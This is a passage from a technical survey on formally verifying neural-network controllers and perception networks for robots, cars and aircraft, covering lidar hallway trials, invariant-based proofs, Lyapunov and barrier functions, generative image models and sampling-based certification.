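Ivanov and colleagues then tested the 12 networks that use 21 beams on a car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each network drove ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. If a beam bounces off a reflective surface and never returns to the sensor, the car gets the same reading as if there were no wall in that direction. This is the same kind of error as the 0.3-metre overestimate in the example, but it can be several metres.

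With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs ended without a wall collision, compared with 72 of 120 in the unmodified hallway. The table groups the networks by how finely Verisig had to divide the starting range to prove them safe.

| Slice width needed for the proof | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| 0.2 cm | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
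| No proof | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When reflections were rare, the verified networks in Ivanov and colleagues' trials drove safely in 90 of 100 runs, and the two networks without a proof did at least as well. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in these conditions, but the trials are better evidence for the accuracy of the lidar model than for the value of a proof. With the car standing still, over 90 per cent of the beams that weren't reflected came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction.

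Verified networks crashed ten times in the hallway that best matched the model, where the theorem rules out crashes. Ivanov and colleagues blame lidar faults that they couldn't eliminate. The trials also used an easier standard than the proofs, counting a run as safe even if the car came within 0.3 metres of a wall, as long as it didn't touch it.

In the unmodified hallway, the networks that were easiest to verify did best. The training algorithm may explain most of the difference, since six of the seven networks in the top row were trained with TD3, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, finished only 2 of its 10 runs safely. Sensitivity to small changes may also have played a part. In simulation, Ivanov and colleagues noticed that networks needing narrower slices took very different paths after small changes in the starting position, and such networks would probably also react badly to a few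 false readings.

The lidar faults were easy to reproduce. When Ivanov and colleagues simulated four of the networks with five random beams missing around the corner, 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of the runs were safe. On the physical car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs. A verifier could in principle include such faults in the sensor model, but the property would then be false for these networks. Attempts to train a network to cope with the faults failed.

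The bounds that He and colleagues certified for the Jackal robot apply only to single decisions near recorded states, while the F1/10 proofs cover the car's behavior over about 70 consecutive decisions.

### Safe starting points in a known room

An engineer can ask from which states the robot will never collide, instead of fixing the starting set in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) presents a method for this. The method requires a complete map of the room, with straight-edged obstacles, and a robot whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the network's output. The robot's lidar beams must always point in the same directions, as they do on a quadrotor that moves without turning.

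The fixed beam directions avoid the difficulty that cosines caused in verifying the F1/10 car. If a beam always points east and hits a wall 5 metres east of the origin, its reading is 5 − x, where x is the robot's position east of the origin in metres. This reading is linear in the robot's position, and the formula changes only when the beam hits a different wall. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the room into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. They find the borders by drawing lines backwards along each beam direction from every obstacle corner.

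The method then works backwards from collisions:

1. For each pair of regions, a solver checks whether the network can take the robot from some point in one to some point in the other in a single step. The robot's speed and any other state variables are divided into ranges as well.
2. Every region that overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the room counts as unsafe.
3. Every region from which the robot can reach an unsafe region in one step also becomes unsafe, and this repeats until nothing changes.

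The remaining regions lead only to each other, so together they form an invariant set, and a robot that starts in one of them stays safe for all time. The method never accepts an unsafe starting point, but it can reject safe ones, because it discards a whole region if any point in it is unsafe.

Dividing a room layout with 12 corners and 298 beams into 142,487 regions took only 87 seconds, but analysing the network took much longer. For each region, Sun and colleagues first worked out which combinations of active and inactive neurons were possible. For a network with 32 neurons in a single layer, the solver took under 3 seconds to find that only 11 of 4.3 billion combinations were possible in one region. A network with 62 neurons in three layers took three and a half hours, longer than one with 702 neurons in a single layer.

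For a network with two layers of 40 neurons, this preparation took about two minutes per region on average. At that rate, the smallest number of regions in the study, 111, would take about four hours, and 142,487 regions would take more than 200 days. Sun and colleagues tested the steps separately and did not report a complete run or the size of a safe set, so the study shows that the approach is sound but not that it was practical for a real room.

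The guarantee also has gaps that a robot's designer would need to close. It covers only a point robot with exact sensor readings. It also defines safety only at the moments when the network makes a decision, so a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle between two decisions and still count as safe. Adding a margin around each obstacle would help account for the robot's size and its motion between decisions, but the lidar model would still have to use the obstacles' true edges.

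### Unlimited time from a braking rule

Control engineers have already worked out invariants for some problems by hand, and a network proof can build on them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE that does this. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving facts about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. VerSAILLE has three steps:

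1. The engineer proves in the logic that a robot is safe for unlimited time if its actions always stay within certain limits, called a control envelope.
2. Software turns the envelope into a formula that specifies which actions are allowed in each state.
3. A verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

If the answer is UNSAT, the network's actions all lie within the envelope and the guarantee from the first step applies to it.

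Adaptive cruise control shows how the envelope works. Let p be the distance to the car ahead, s the speed at which the gap is closing and B the strongest available braking. The invariant requires p > 0 and

2Bp ≥ s²

so the car always has enough room to brake. If the network makes a decision at least every T seconds, an acceleration a is acceptable only if the condition will still hold T seconds later. The paper's printed formulas mix two sign conventions. With a positive when the car speeds up, and for a gap that is still closing after T seconds, the requirement is:

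2B(p − sT − aT²/2) > (s + aT)²

The car from the start of this section is closing at 20 metres per second, with B = 5 and an obstacle 50 metres ahead. It is inside the invariant because 2 × 5 × 50 = 500 is at least 20² = 400. If T is one second and the car keeps its speed, it will be 30 metres away and unable to stop in time. Braking at 2 metres per second squared isn't enough either (310 against 324), but braking at 3 is (315 against 289). A network that satisfies this requirement throughout the invariant can't leave the car unable to stop in time, as the 30-metre rule could.

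Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the squared terms directly. Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, encloses these terms between straight lines, divides the input space into pieces that don't overlap and passes each piece to an ordinary verifier. A violation reported by the verifier may come from the straight-line approximation, so Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and uses a second solver to check the original condition there. This check involves only the network's few inputs, not its neurons, and makes the method complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

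The first version of the study, from February 2024, describes two cruise-control networks that Teuber and colleagues trained, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. Analysing them took 53 to 144 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of inputs, and simulations from those states led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting some training runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe except at distances below 0.08, presumably in metres, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

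The researchers also compared their tool with reachability software on a sample containing 0.009 per cent of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, while CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no conclusion. The new tool took 70 seconds to prove that the car was safe for an unlimited time from all the states. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the new tool started from an invariant that people had already proved, while the others had to calculate the car's motion from scratch.

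When Teuber and colleagues tried to check the invariant with NNV instead, they had to replace its curved boundary with straight edges that lay inside it. With some settings, NNV then wrongly verified the original network, which was known to be unsafe, because the straight edges excluded the states closest to the boundary. In those states, the car has almost no braking distance to spare and unsafe actions are most likely.

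The cruise-control guarantee applies only if the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the network receives exact measurements and full braking is always available. If the car ahead brakes, the distance can shrink faster than it can in the model.

### Aircraft that fly level

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified belong to a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, or 270 ReLUs in total, and the last instruction given to the pilot determines which network produces the next one. They checked eight of these networks for cases in which the other aircraft flies level, with a height difference of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until the two aircraft meet.

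Teuber and colleagues proved two of the networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of the input space that contained a violation, and the lists ranged from 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network reverses the instruction to an equally steep descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

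The two proofs of safety for unlimited time cover only instructions to climb or descend, not the network's decisions that no instruction is needed. When the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search found violations for both networks. Since each instruction can switch control to a different network, an aircraft could also start with one of the two safe networks and end up with one of the six unsafe ones.

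Proof assistants can also be used to prove safety over unlimited time. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) used them to prove that a car stays on a road in a crosswind, again by combining a verified property of the network with induction. Their output property is linear, so they didn't need anything like Mosaic.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

If nobody has worked out an invariant by hand, training can sometimes produce one. The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the robot's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. In the example of the robot and the obstacle, V = d − 0.25 works for all distances of at least 0.25, because each step halves V.

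Engineers often train V as a neural network alongside the controller, then use a verifier to check whether any state in a region X fails to reduce it. An UNSAT result means that no such state exists, but a single step could still carry the robot out of X, where the decrease in V hasn't been verified. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore adds a second region that contains every state the robot can reach from X in one step. The engineer picks a value c lower than any value of V in the part of this larger region that lies outside X. If the robot starts in X with V below c, V is still below c after the next step, so the robot is still in X. These states therefore form an invariant set, and every path that starts there leads to the target.

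This invariant is a certified *region of attraction*. It may be much smaller than the full set of states from which the robot would reach the target, because it depends on the choice of V. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes work by Chang and colleagues that used neural Lyapunov functions to certify regions up to 600 per cent larger than those for a standard linear controller. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports further gains over earlier methods. A larger certified region can result from a better V alone, without any change in the robot's behaviour.

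Such proofs remain limited to systems with few state variables. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit for exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions at six to twelve variables. Verification time grows quickly with the number of state variables. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that V decreases took less than a second for a pendulum. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the same check took between one and two hours on a CPU and about 5 to 8 minutes on a GPU.

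A Lyapunov function shows that the robot reaches its target, but the robot could still hit an obstacle on the way. A *barrier function* is used to rule out collisions. Its value is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones, and the proof shows that the robot can never cross the threshold between them. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) combines the two into one verified function, which shows that a controller can reach the target and avoid the unsafe region. The method also accounts for the limited force of motors, because a proof without those limits could rely on a swerve that the robot can't perform. Including the limits made verification slower. The evidence consists of small numerical examples and simulated paths.

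Proofs of this kind can also depend on physical conditions that are easy to overlook. *Learning Regions of Attraction* points out that an earlier stability result for a path-following quadrotor assumed that thrust never drops to zero near the path, but guaranteed positive thrust only very close to it.

The motion model may be an approximation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a quadrotor stability benchmark in that year's verifier contest that used the aircraft's nonlinear equations of motion. One of the benchmark's two models also had to estimate the quadrotor's state from sensor output. Ladner and colleagues explain that, for the 2026 contest, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. More verifiers can handle the resulting queries, but an UNSAT answer proves only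 that the controller stabilises the quadrotor as the ReLU network models it.

To apply the proof to the real quadrotor, an engineer needs a limit on the model's error. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes an earlier method that obtains such a limit by bounding how fast the functions involved can change. In the example of the robot and the obstacle, if the model's prediction of d can be off by up to 1 centimetre per step, V is at most half its previous value plus 0.01. V is then certain to shrink only while it is above 0.02, so the proof guarantees only that the robot gets to within about 2 centimetres of its target distance.

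## Properties of perception networks

In the F1/10 proofs, the verifier could calculate the lidar readings from the car's position and the shape of the hallway. A camera image also depends on the light, the weather, the dirt on the lens and everything else in view. To prove that a network reports a person whenever an image contains one, an engineer would first have to define which arrays of pixel values contain a person, and nobody has a formula for that. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the same problem for an emergency brake, where the set of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead has no precise mathematical description.

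Researchers therefore prove substitutes. Let f be the network, x* a recorded image and s the true pose, meaning the position and orientation of the camera or object. Three kinds of property are common:

- *Pixel stability*: ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x* by at most ε.
- *Physical stability*: the output barely changes, or stays above a threshold, while a physical condition such as brightness, blur or camera position varies over a stated range.
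- *Pose error*: ‖f(x) − s‖ ≤ η for every image x in a set of scenes, where s is the true pose in that image.

Only the pose-error property compares the network's output with the truth. A network that outputs "2 metres" for every image is perfectly stable, whether or not that is correct. In the 2023 talk *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Changliu Liu recommended the pose-error property for robots that estimate the pose of objects, with camera movement and lighting as the conditions to vary. She contrasted proofs about a sample of panda pictures with a proof about all panda pictures, which is what a user would want.

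### Small changes to recorded images

The image set for pixel stability is a norm ball around a recorded image. Defining this set requires no camera model, but the set excludes most real changes in viewpoint or lighting.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked pixel stability for a Boeing network that labels obstacles in front of an approaching aircraft as a vehicle, a person or something new. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers. Their verifier, Venus, is sound and complete. It translates the query into linear constraints, using integer variables to record which neurons are active. They chose 20 correctly classified images and allowed two hours for each.

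| Radius ε | Proved | Average time | Counterexample found | Average time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 2,500 s | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2,720 s | 2 | 4,850 s | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 10 | 4,200 s | 10 |

An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so if the software scales them to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 ≈ 0.004 apart. Changing one pixel by one level therefore takes the image outside the balls of radius 0.0001 and 0.001. Unless the software resizes or smooths images first, the recorded image is the only one in those balls that a camera could deliver, and the engineer could check it by running the network once. Under the same condition, a camera could not deliver either of the two counterexamples at 0.001. A radius of 0.01 allows changes of two levels, but Venus proved nothing at that radius. In one of its counterexamples,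 the classification changed from vehicle to unknown object.

Much of the difficulty comes from the pixels, as a second Boeing network in the study shows. This network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, using eight numbers for their positions, headings and speeds. Venus settled each query in under a second. All 50 samples without a collision kept their label up to the largest radius, 1.5, and 45 to 48 of the 50 collision samples kept theirs, depending on the radius.

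In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to prove pixel stability for a small robot car that follows a track of Lego road plates. Their network, which has about 234,000 parameters, takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the track's centre. They trained one version normally on 385 photographs, and another with an added penalty whenever a small pixel change moved the output too far.

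No proof was obtained for either version. The property is violated if either of the two coordinates changes by more than δ. α,β-CROWN needed modification before it could check a network that outputs coordinates instead of a class. Two other verifiers didn't support the network's layers, a third stopped with an error, and a fourth returned "unknown" after five seconds.

The NNV tool did return bounds for one test image. With ε = 0.001, it bounded the horizontal coordinate output by the normally trained network between 9 and 107, on an image 112 pixels wide. With ε = 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Adding the extra penalty in training didn't tighten the bounds. Bukhari and colleagues take these results to mean that the network is sensitive to small changes, but outer bounds can't show that, because the true range might be only a pixel or two, with the rest coming from the approximation.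 They note elsewhere that verifiers struggle with two of the layer types in this network, max-pooling and tanh.

### Fire intensity and sensor blur

Physical stability can be easier to check than stability to arbitrary pixel changes, because the query varies a few physical quantities instead of thousands of pixels. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) checks two such properties for an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious patches in infrared video. A second network, which is the one verified, has 92,481 parameters and scores each patch, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The second network's input is a 25 × 25 pixel patch from two consecutive frames, with the fire only in the later one.

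The first property requires that making a fire brighter never pushes the score below its original value. The study took real backgrounds b from recorded flights, planted an artificial fire pattern t in each, and scaled the pattern by a factor s between 1 and 2:

image = b + s × t

This formula is linear in s, so Refaeli and colleagues added it to the network as an extra first layer. Each query then has one input, s, instead of 1,250 pixel values. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 queries, one per background, in less than five minutes each on a single processor. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56 per cent) and found counterexamples for 877.

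Neither a proof nor a counterexample fully settles whether the detector works. The property can be proved even if the score rises until s = 1.5 and then falls, as long as it ends above its starting value. A counterexample may be a tiny drop in a score that is still far above the alarm threshold, and the study doesn't report how large the drops were.

The second property is closer to what a fire service needs. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a square of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between units of the same sensor. The property has four inputs, and it requires the score to stay above the alarm threshold for every position of the fire within the central pixel (two coordinates), every amount of blur within the manufacturing tolerance, and every intensity in the operating range.

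The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verifiers can't handle, so the study trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and connected this network to the detector. With one GPU and four hours per query, the results were much weaker:

| Result | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 8,014 s |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 11% | 44 s |
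| Timed out | 1,251 | 62% | 4-hour limit |

These add up to 2,011 queries, although the description of the experiment gives 1,698. The study's overall average of 2,188 seconds counts each timed-out query as zero. Counting them at the four-hour limit raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours.

The proofs use images of real backgrounds with artificial fires. They don't cover fires of other shapes, backgrounds that no flight recorded, or fires that the first network fails to pick out. They also depend on the imitation of the blur formula. Its error was below the sensor's noise on test samples, but nobody has proved a limit for all four inputs, which Refaeli and colleagues list as future work. With a proved limit, queries could account for the error by letting each of the 25 pixels vary slightly, but this would add 25 inputs to queries that already time out in most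 cases.

### Camera movement in rendered scenes

To vary the camera's position, a verifier needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. For a continuous range of camera poses, the method computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value. One example covers 10 centimetres of sideways movement, compared with about a hundredth of a millimetre in the indoor-robot benchmark of the 2026 verifier contest. The method handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and ran 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which works on scenes made of flat polygons.

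The resulting bounds form a box, which any network verifier accepts, but the box contains many images that no camera pose produces. If the edge of a dark door moves across 20 pixels in one row as the camera shifts, the real images have about 20 edge positions, all with dark pixels on one side and light pixels on the other. The box allows each of the 20 pixels to be dark or light independently, which gives about a million patterns, as well as every shade in between. A counterexample may therefore look nothing like a door. The 10-centimetre example shows that the method can bound the images, which is easier than proving that a network behaves well on all of them.

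Other researchers have avoided boxes by dividing the scene into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image. Bukhari and colleagues describe a 2023 procedure by Habeeb and others that analyzes a vehicle's path from region to region, much as Sun and colleagues did with lidar. Cai and colleagues object that such geometric models don't apply to complex scenes.

In either case, the proof covers only renderings of the model. A chair moved after the scan, or sunlight from a different angle, produces images outside that set.

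### Error against the true pose

A pose-error property has to allow for the limits of the camera. Suppose a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 375/d pixels wide at a distance of d metres. If it appears between 37 and 38 pixels wide, the distance could be anything from 9.87 to 10.14 metres, a range of 27 centimetres. If it appears between 9 and 10 pixels wide, the distance could be anything from 37.5 to 41.7 metres, a range of 4.2 metres. When two poses produce the same image, the network gives the same answer for both, so its error is at least half the distance between them for one of the poses. A single bound η for all distances therefore has to be large enough to cover the error at the farthest ones.

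Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, prove a bound on the error in estimating a camera's pose from its image of a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. The equations for a pinhole camera determine which pixels the object fills from each pose. Santa Cruz and colleagues write these equations as a network whose weights come from the camera's dimensions and the object's outline instead of from training. They train a second network to estimate the pose from the first network's black-and-white images, and certify the second network's error over the whole range of poses, including poses that weren't in the training data.

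The certificate has three main conditions:

- The whole object is in view.
- The real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise.
- Any two poses that produce the same image are close together. A plain octagon looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees, for example, so the method has to exclude some orientations.

A real image that meets these conditions is inside the set, so the link to the camera is much more explicit than in the other studies. In tests with a traffic sign and an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates stayed within the certified bound. However, the robot can't directly check the noise condition while it drives, because the ideal image depends on the pose it is trying to find. The framework also includes a certified detector for scenes with other objects in view. The framework doesn't help with objects whose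 outline isn't known in advance, such as a person or a pothole.

### Images from a generator

For scenes without a simple geometry, researchers train a second network to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz who co-wrote *Reluplex*.) A camera on the wing takes images, which software shrinks to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A perception network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns both estimates into a steering angle.

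Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images they collected from a flight simulator. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the originals. This generator takes the aircraft's true position and heading, plus two latent variables, which are extra numbers meant to cover whatever else differs between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Because verifiers couldn't easily handle the original generator, Katz and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to copy it.

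They then connected the generator's output to the perception network's input. The combined network takes four numbers and outputs a steering angle, so a closed-loop method can treat it like any controller with few inputs. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering angles in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

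The property covers only images that the generator can produce, and the choice of generator affects how hard the proof is. Katz and colleagues also trained a generator that produced only views of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof over those images would cover fewer situations and probably be easier to find. It would be easier still with a generator that produces a single image for each state.

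They made one such restriction themselves after noticing in their first verification results that the generator often produced artefacts when the latent variables were close to their limits of −1 and 1. They narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the possible combinations. This is reasonable if the excluded images don't look like a runway, but the verifier no longer checks any image that only those combinations could produce.

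To measure what the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image it could produce to each of the 10,000 training images, with the aircraft in the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. Exact matches are unlikely, so strictly speaking the theorem probably covers hardly any of the simulator's images. The verification could be extended to all images within a small distance of each generated image, with that distance large enough to reach the training images, but Katz and colleagues left this combination of generated images and pixel noise to later work. It would still cover only images similar to those from one 200-metre stretch of one runway in a simulator.

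Later results suggest that the remaining differences could matter. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a similar taxiing aircraft with 8 × 16 images and no generator. Changing each pixel by at most 0.021 was enough to steer the aircraft out of its safe area. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the 2021 generator's typical pixel error on new simulator images was 0.041. If both studies scale pixels the same way, that is about twice the largest change in the attack. Real images wouldn't necessarily cause the same failure, because the attack uses the worst possible changes and the generator's errors aren't selected to cause harm, but a small average error isn't evidence that real images couldn't cause it.

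### Tighter proofs and better generators

Cai and colleagues reused the 2021 taxiing generator and improved the proof. The original method computed a separate range of steering angles for each cell and rounded the result to whole cells after every step. They instead tracked how the steering angle depends on the aircraft's state and analysed two steps at a time. This reduced the region in which the aircraft is proved to eventually stay from 661 cells to 240, or from 4.0 to 1.5 per cent of the grid. The proof still covers the same set of images, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

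They also introduced a harder problem, an emergency brake that has to stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The generator produces 32 × 32 pixel images, and the grid's 10,000 cells cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell that the earlier method had left undecided. They used several methods in turn, including one that works backwards from the collision and proved safety for 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

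| Images | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN | 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from a world model | 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are due to the limits of the car's brakes rather than its camera. The maximum braking in the model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, roughly 3,150 of the 10,000 cells lead to a collision even if the car brakes fully from the start.

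The *world model* in the last row is Akinwande and colleagues' replacement for the GAN. Like the GAN, it is a network that turns a state into an image, but each of its latent variables stands for a physical quantity, such as the lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of lighting conditions, which an engineer can compare with the conditions outdoors. With a GAN, the proof covers latent values between two limits, and nobody can say which conditions those are. However, the world model has no other source of variation, so it leaves out any effect that its designers didn't include.

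The world models also matched new simulator images more closely. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the colour world model reached 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. Training may explain part of the difference, since the world model was trained to do well on this score, while a GAN is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. On the taxiing images, a world model about the same size as the 2021 generator lowered the typical pixel error from 0.041 to 0.032. Akinwande and colleagues didn't repeat the taxiing proof with this model.

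To make the colour proof practical, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the perception network. In a separate comparison, they gave the verifier 10 GPU-hours for each of several networks. It proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network and 10 with the original, much larger one. But the small network's distance estimates were less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 metres for the original.

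Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world models to a camera, and that they used only simulated images. Boeing's full taxiing network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes pictures of a real taxiway as input. Researchers have analysed it statistically instead. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces TaxiNet with a table of how often it makes each error, measured separately on bright and dark images from Boeing, and estimates the probability of failure. This estimate is based on real pictures, but it holds only if future images resemble those in Boeing's collection.

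### From a perception bound to a proof about motion

An engineer can split the argument into two proofs so that the motion proof does not have to model images. The perception proof establishes that the estimate is never off by more than η, and the motion proof assumes this bound. Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that control methods of this kind usually assume the error bound instead of deriving it.

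The braking robot from the previous section shows how the two parts fit together. Its speed is v = ReLU(d − 0.25), where d is the distance to an obstacle, and it moves for half a second between decisions. Suppose it now gets the distance from a camera, with an error e between −η and η. If the robot moves at all, the next distance is:

d − 0.5(d + e − 0.25) = 0.5d + 0.125 − 0.5e

The set d ≥ 0.25 − η is invariant, because if d is in the set, the next distance is too, even in the worst case, e = η. With η = 0.1, a robot that starts between 0.5 and 1 metre away never gets closer than 0.15 metres, and any η below 0.25 rules out a collision.

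The perception proof has to cover the whole invariant. In this example, it must bound the error for every image from 0.15 to 1 metre, including distances below the 0.25 metres at which a robot with perfect sensing would stop. If the proof covers only distances above 0.25 metres, an error within the proven bound can let the robot drift below that limit, where the error of the next estimate has no proven bound and the argument fails.

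A bound that holds only near recorded images fails for a similar reason. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 images with known distances, finds that the network is off by at most 0.05 metres on each, and proves that changing their pixels by up to ε changes the estimate by at most another 0.05 metres. Then η = 0.1 is a valid bound for images within ε of a recorded one and taken from the same distance. But the robot's next image will almost certainly differ from every recorded image by more than ε, and the proof doesn't limit the error there. If the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and a single estimate is 0.8 metres too high, the robot moves 0.525 metres before it takes another image, and so hits the obstacle.

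The remaining argument is statistical. If the error stays within η for 99.9 per cent of images and the robot takes two images per second, the error exceeds η about once every eight minutes on average. These large errors probably won't be spread evenly. Whatever causes a large error in one image, such as glare from a window, is usually still there half a second later, so a proof about the robot's motion may have to allow for ten bad estimates in a row rather than one.

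## Partly certified networks and runtime shields

Most of the networks in the earlier case studies, including nearly all the Turtlebot policies, violated at least one property for some inputs. Retraining such a policy may remove one counterexample and create another. An engineer can instead find where the policy is safe, use it there, and guard the rest with a *shield*. A shield is a runtime component that checks each action against a set of rules and replaces any forbidden action before the robot carries it out.

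### Dividing the input space

The two-neuron policy from the section on verification engines shows how to find the safe part. Its turning margin m is positive, and the policy therefore safe, for every obstacle distance d up to 0.2 metres. Suppose the engineer now needs the rule to hold up to 0.4 metres, with the target's bearing b anywhere from −1 to 1. A single query returns SAT, but separate queries on smaller boxes tell the engineer more:

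| Box | Result | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|
| d from 0 to 0.2, any b | Safe: m is at least 0.1 | 50% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.4, b from −1 to 0 | Safe: m is at least 0.1 | 25% |
| d from 0.3 to 0.4, b from 0.5 to 1 | Unsafe everywhere: m is at most −0.1 | 6.25% |
| The two remaining boxes | Mixed | 18.75% |

The *certified volume* is the share of the input space that a verifier has marked safe, which is 75 per cent here. The policy is actually safe in 84.5 per cent of the space. More cuts would bring the certified volume closer to 84.5 per cent, but it would never reach that figure, because part of the border between safe and unsafe inputs is diagonal and the sides of the boxes are parallel to the axes.

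An UNSAT answer for a box is as strong as any other proof, but the number of queries is a problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that finding every safe region is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. An exact count took them between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with only two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons.

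### Certifying a box by sampling

Marzari and colleagues therefore introduced ε-ProVe, which replaces the verifier's proof with random samples:

1. Draw n random inputs from a box and run the network on each.
2. If all of them are safe, mark the box safe. If all of them are unsafe, mark it unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, split the box and test each part, stopping when the boxes reach a minimum size ε.

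This took less than half a second on the same two-input networks. For one network, it marked 78.5 per cent of the space safe; the exact figure was 79.1 per cent.

The confidence in a safe box follows from a short calculation. Suppose that more than a share q of the box is unsafe. One random input misses the unsafe part with a probability below 1 − q, so n independent inputs all miss it with a probability below:

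(1 − q)ⁿ

Marzari and colleagues used q = 0.005 and n = 3,500, which gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. A box that is more than 0.5 per cent unsafe would pass less than once in 40 million tests. With m boxes, the probability that none of them passes wrongly is at least:

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)ᵐ

For 4,000 boxes this is about 99.99 per cent. The study's theorem counts only the boxes in the final result. A stricter count would include every box tested, even those split later, because each test could wrongly pass a box. With 3,500 samples per box, the difference hardly matters.

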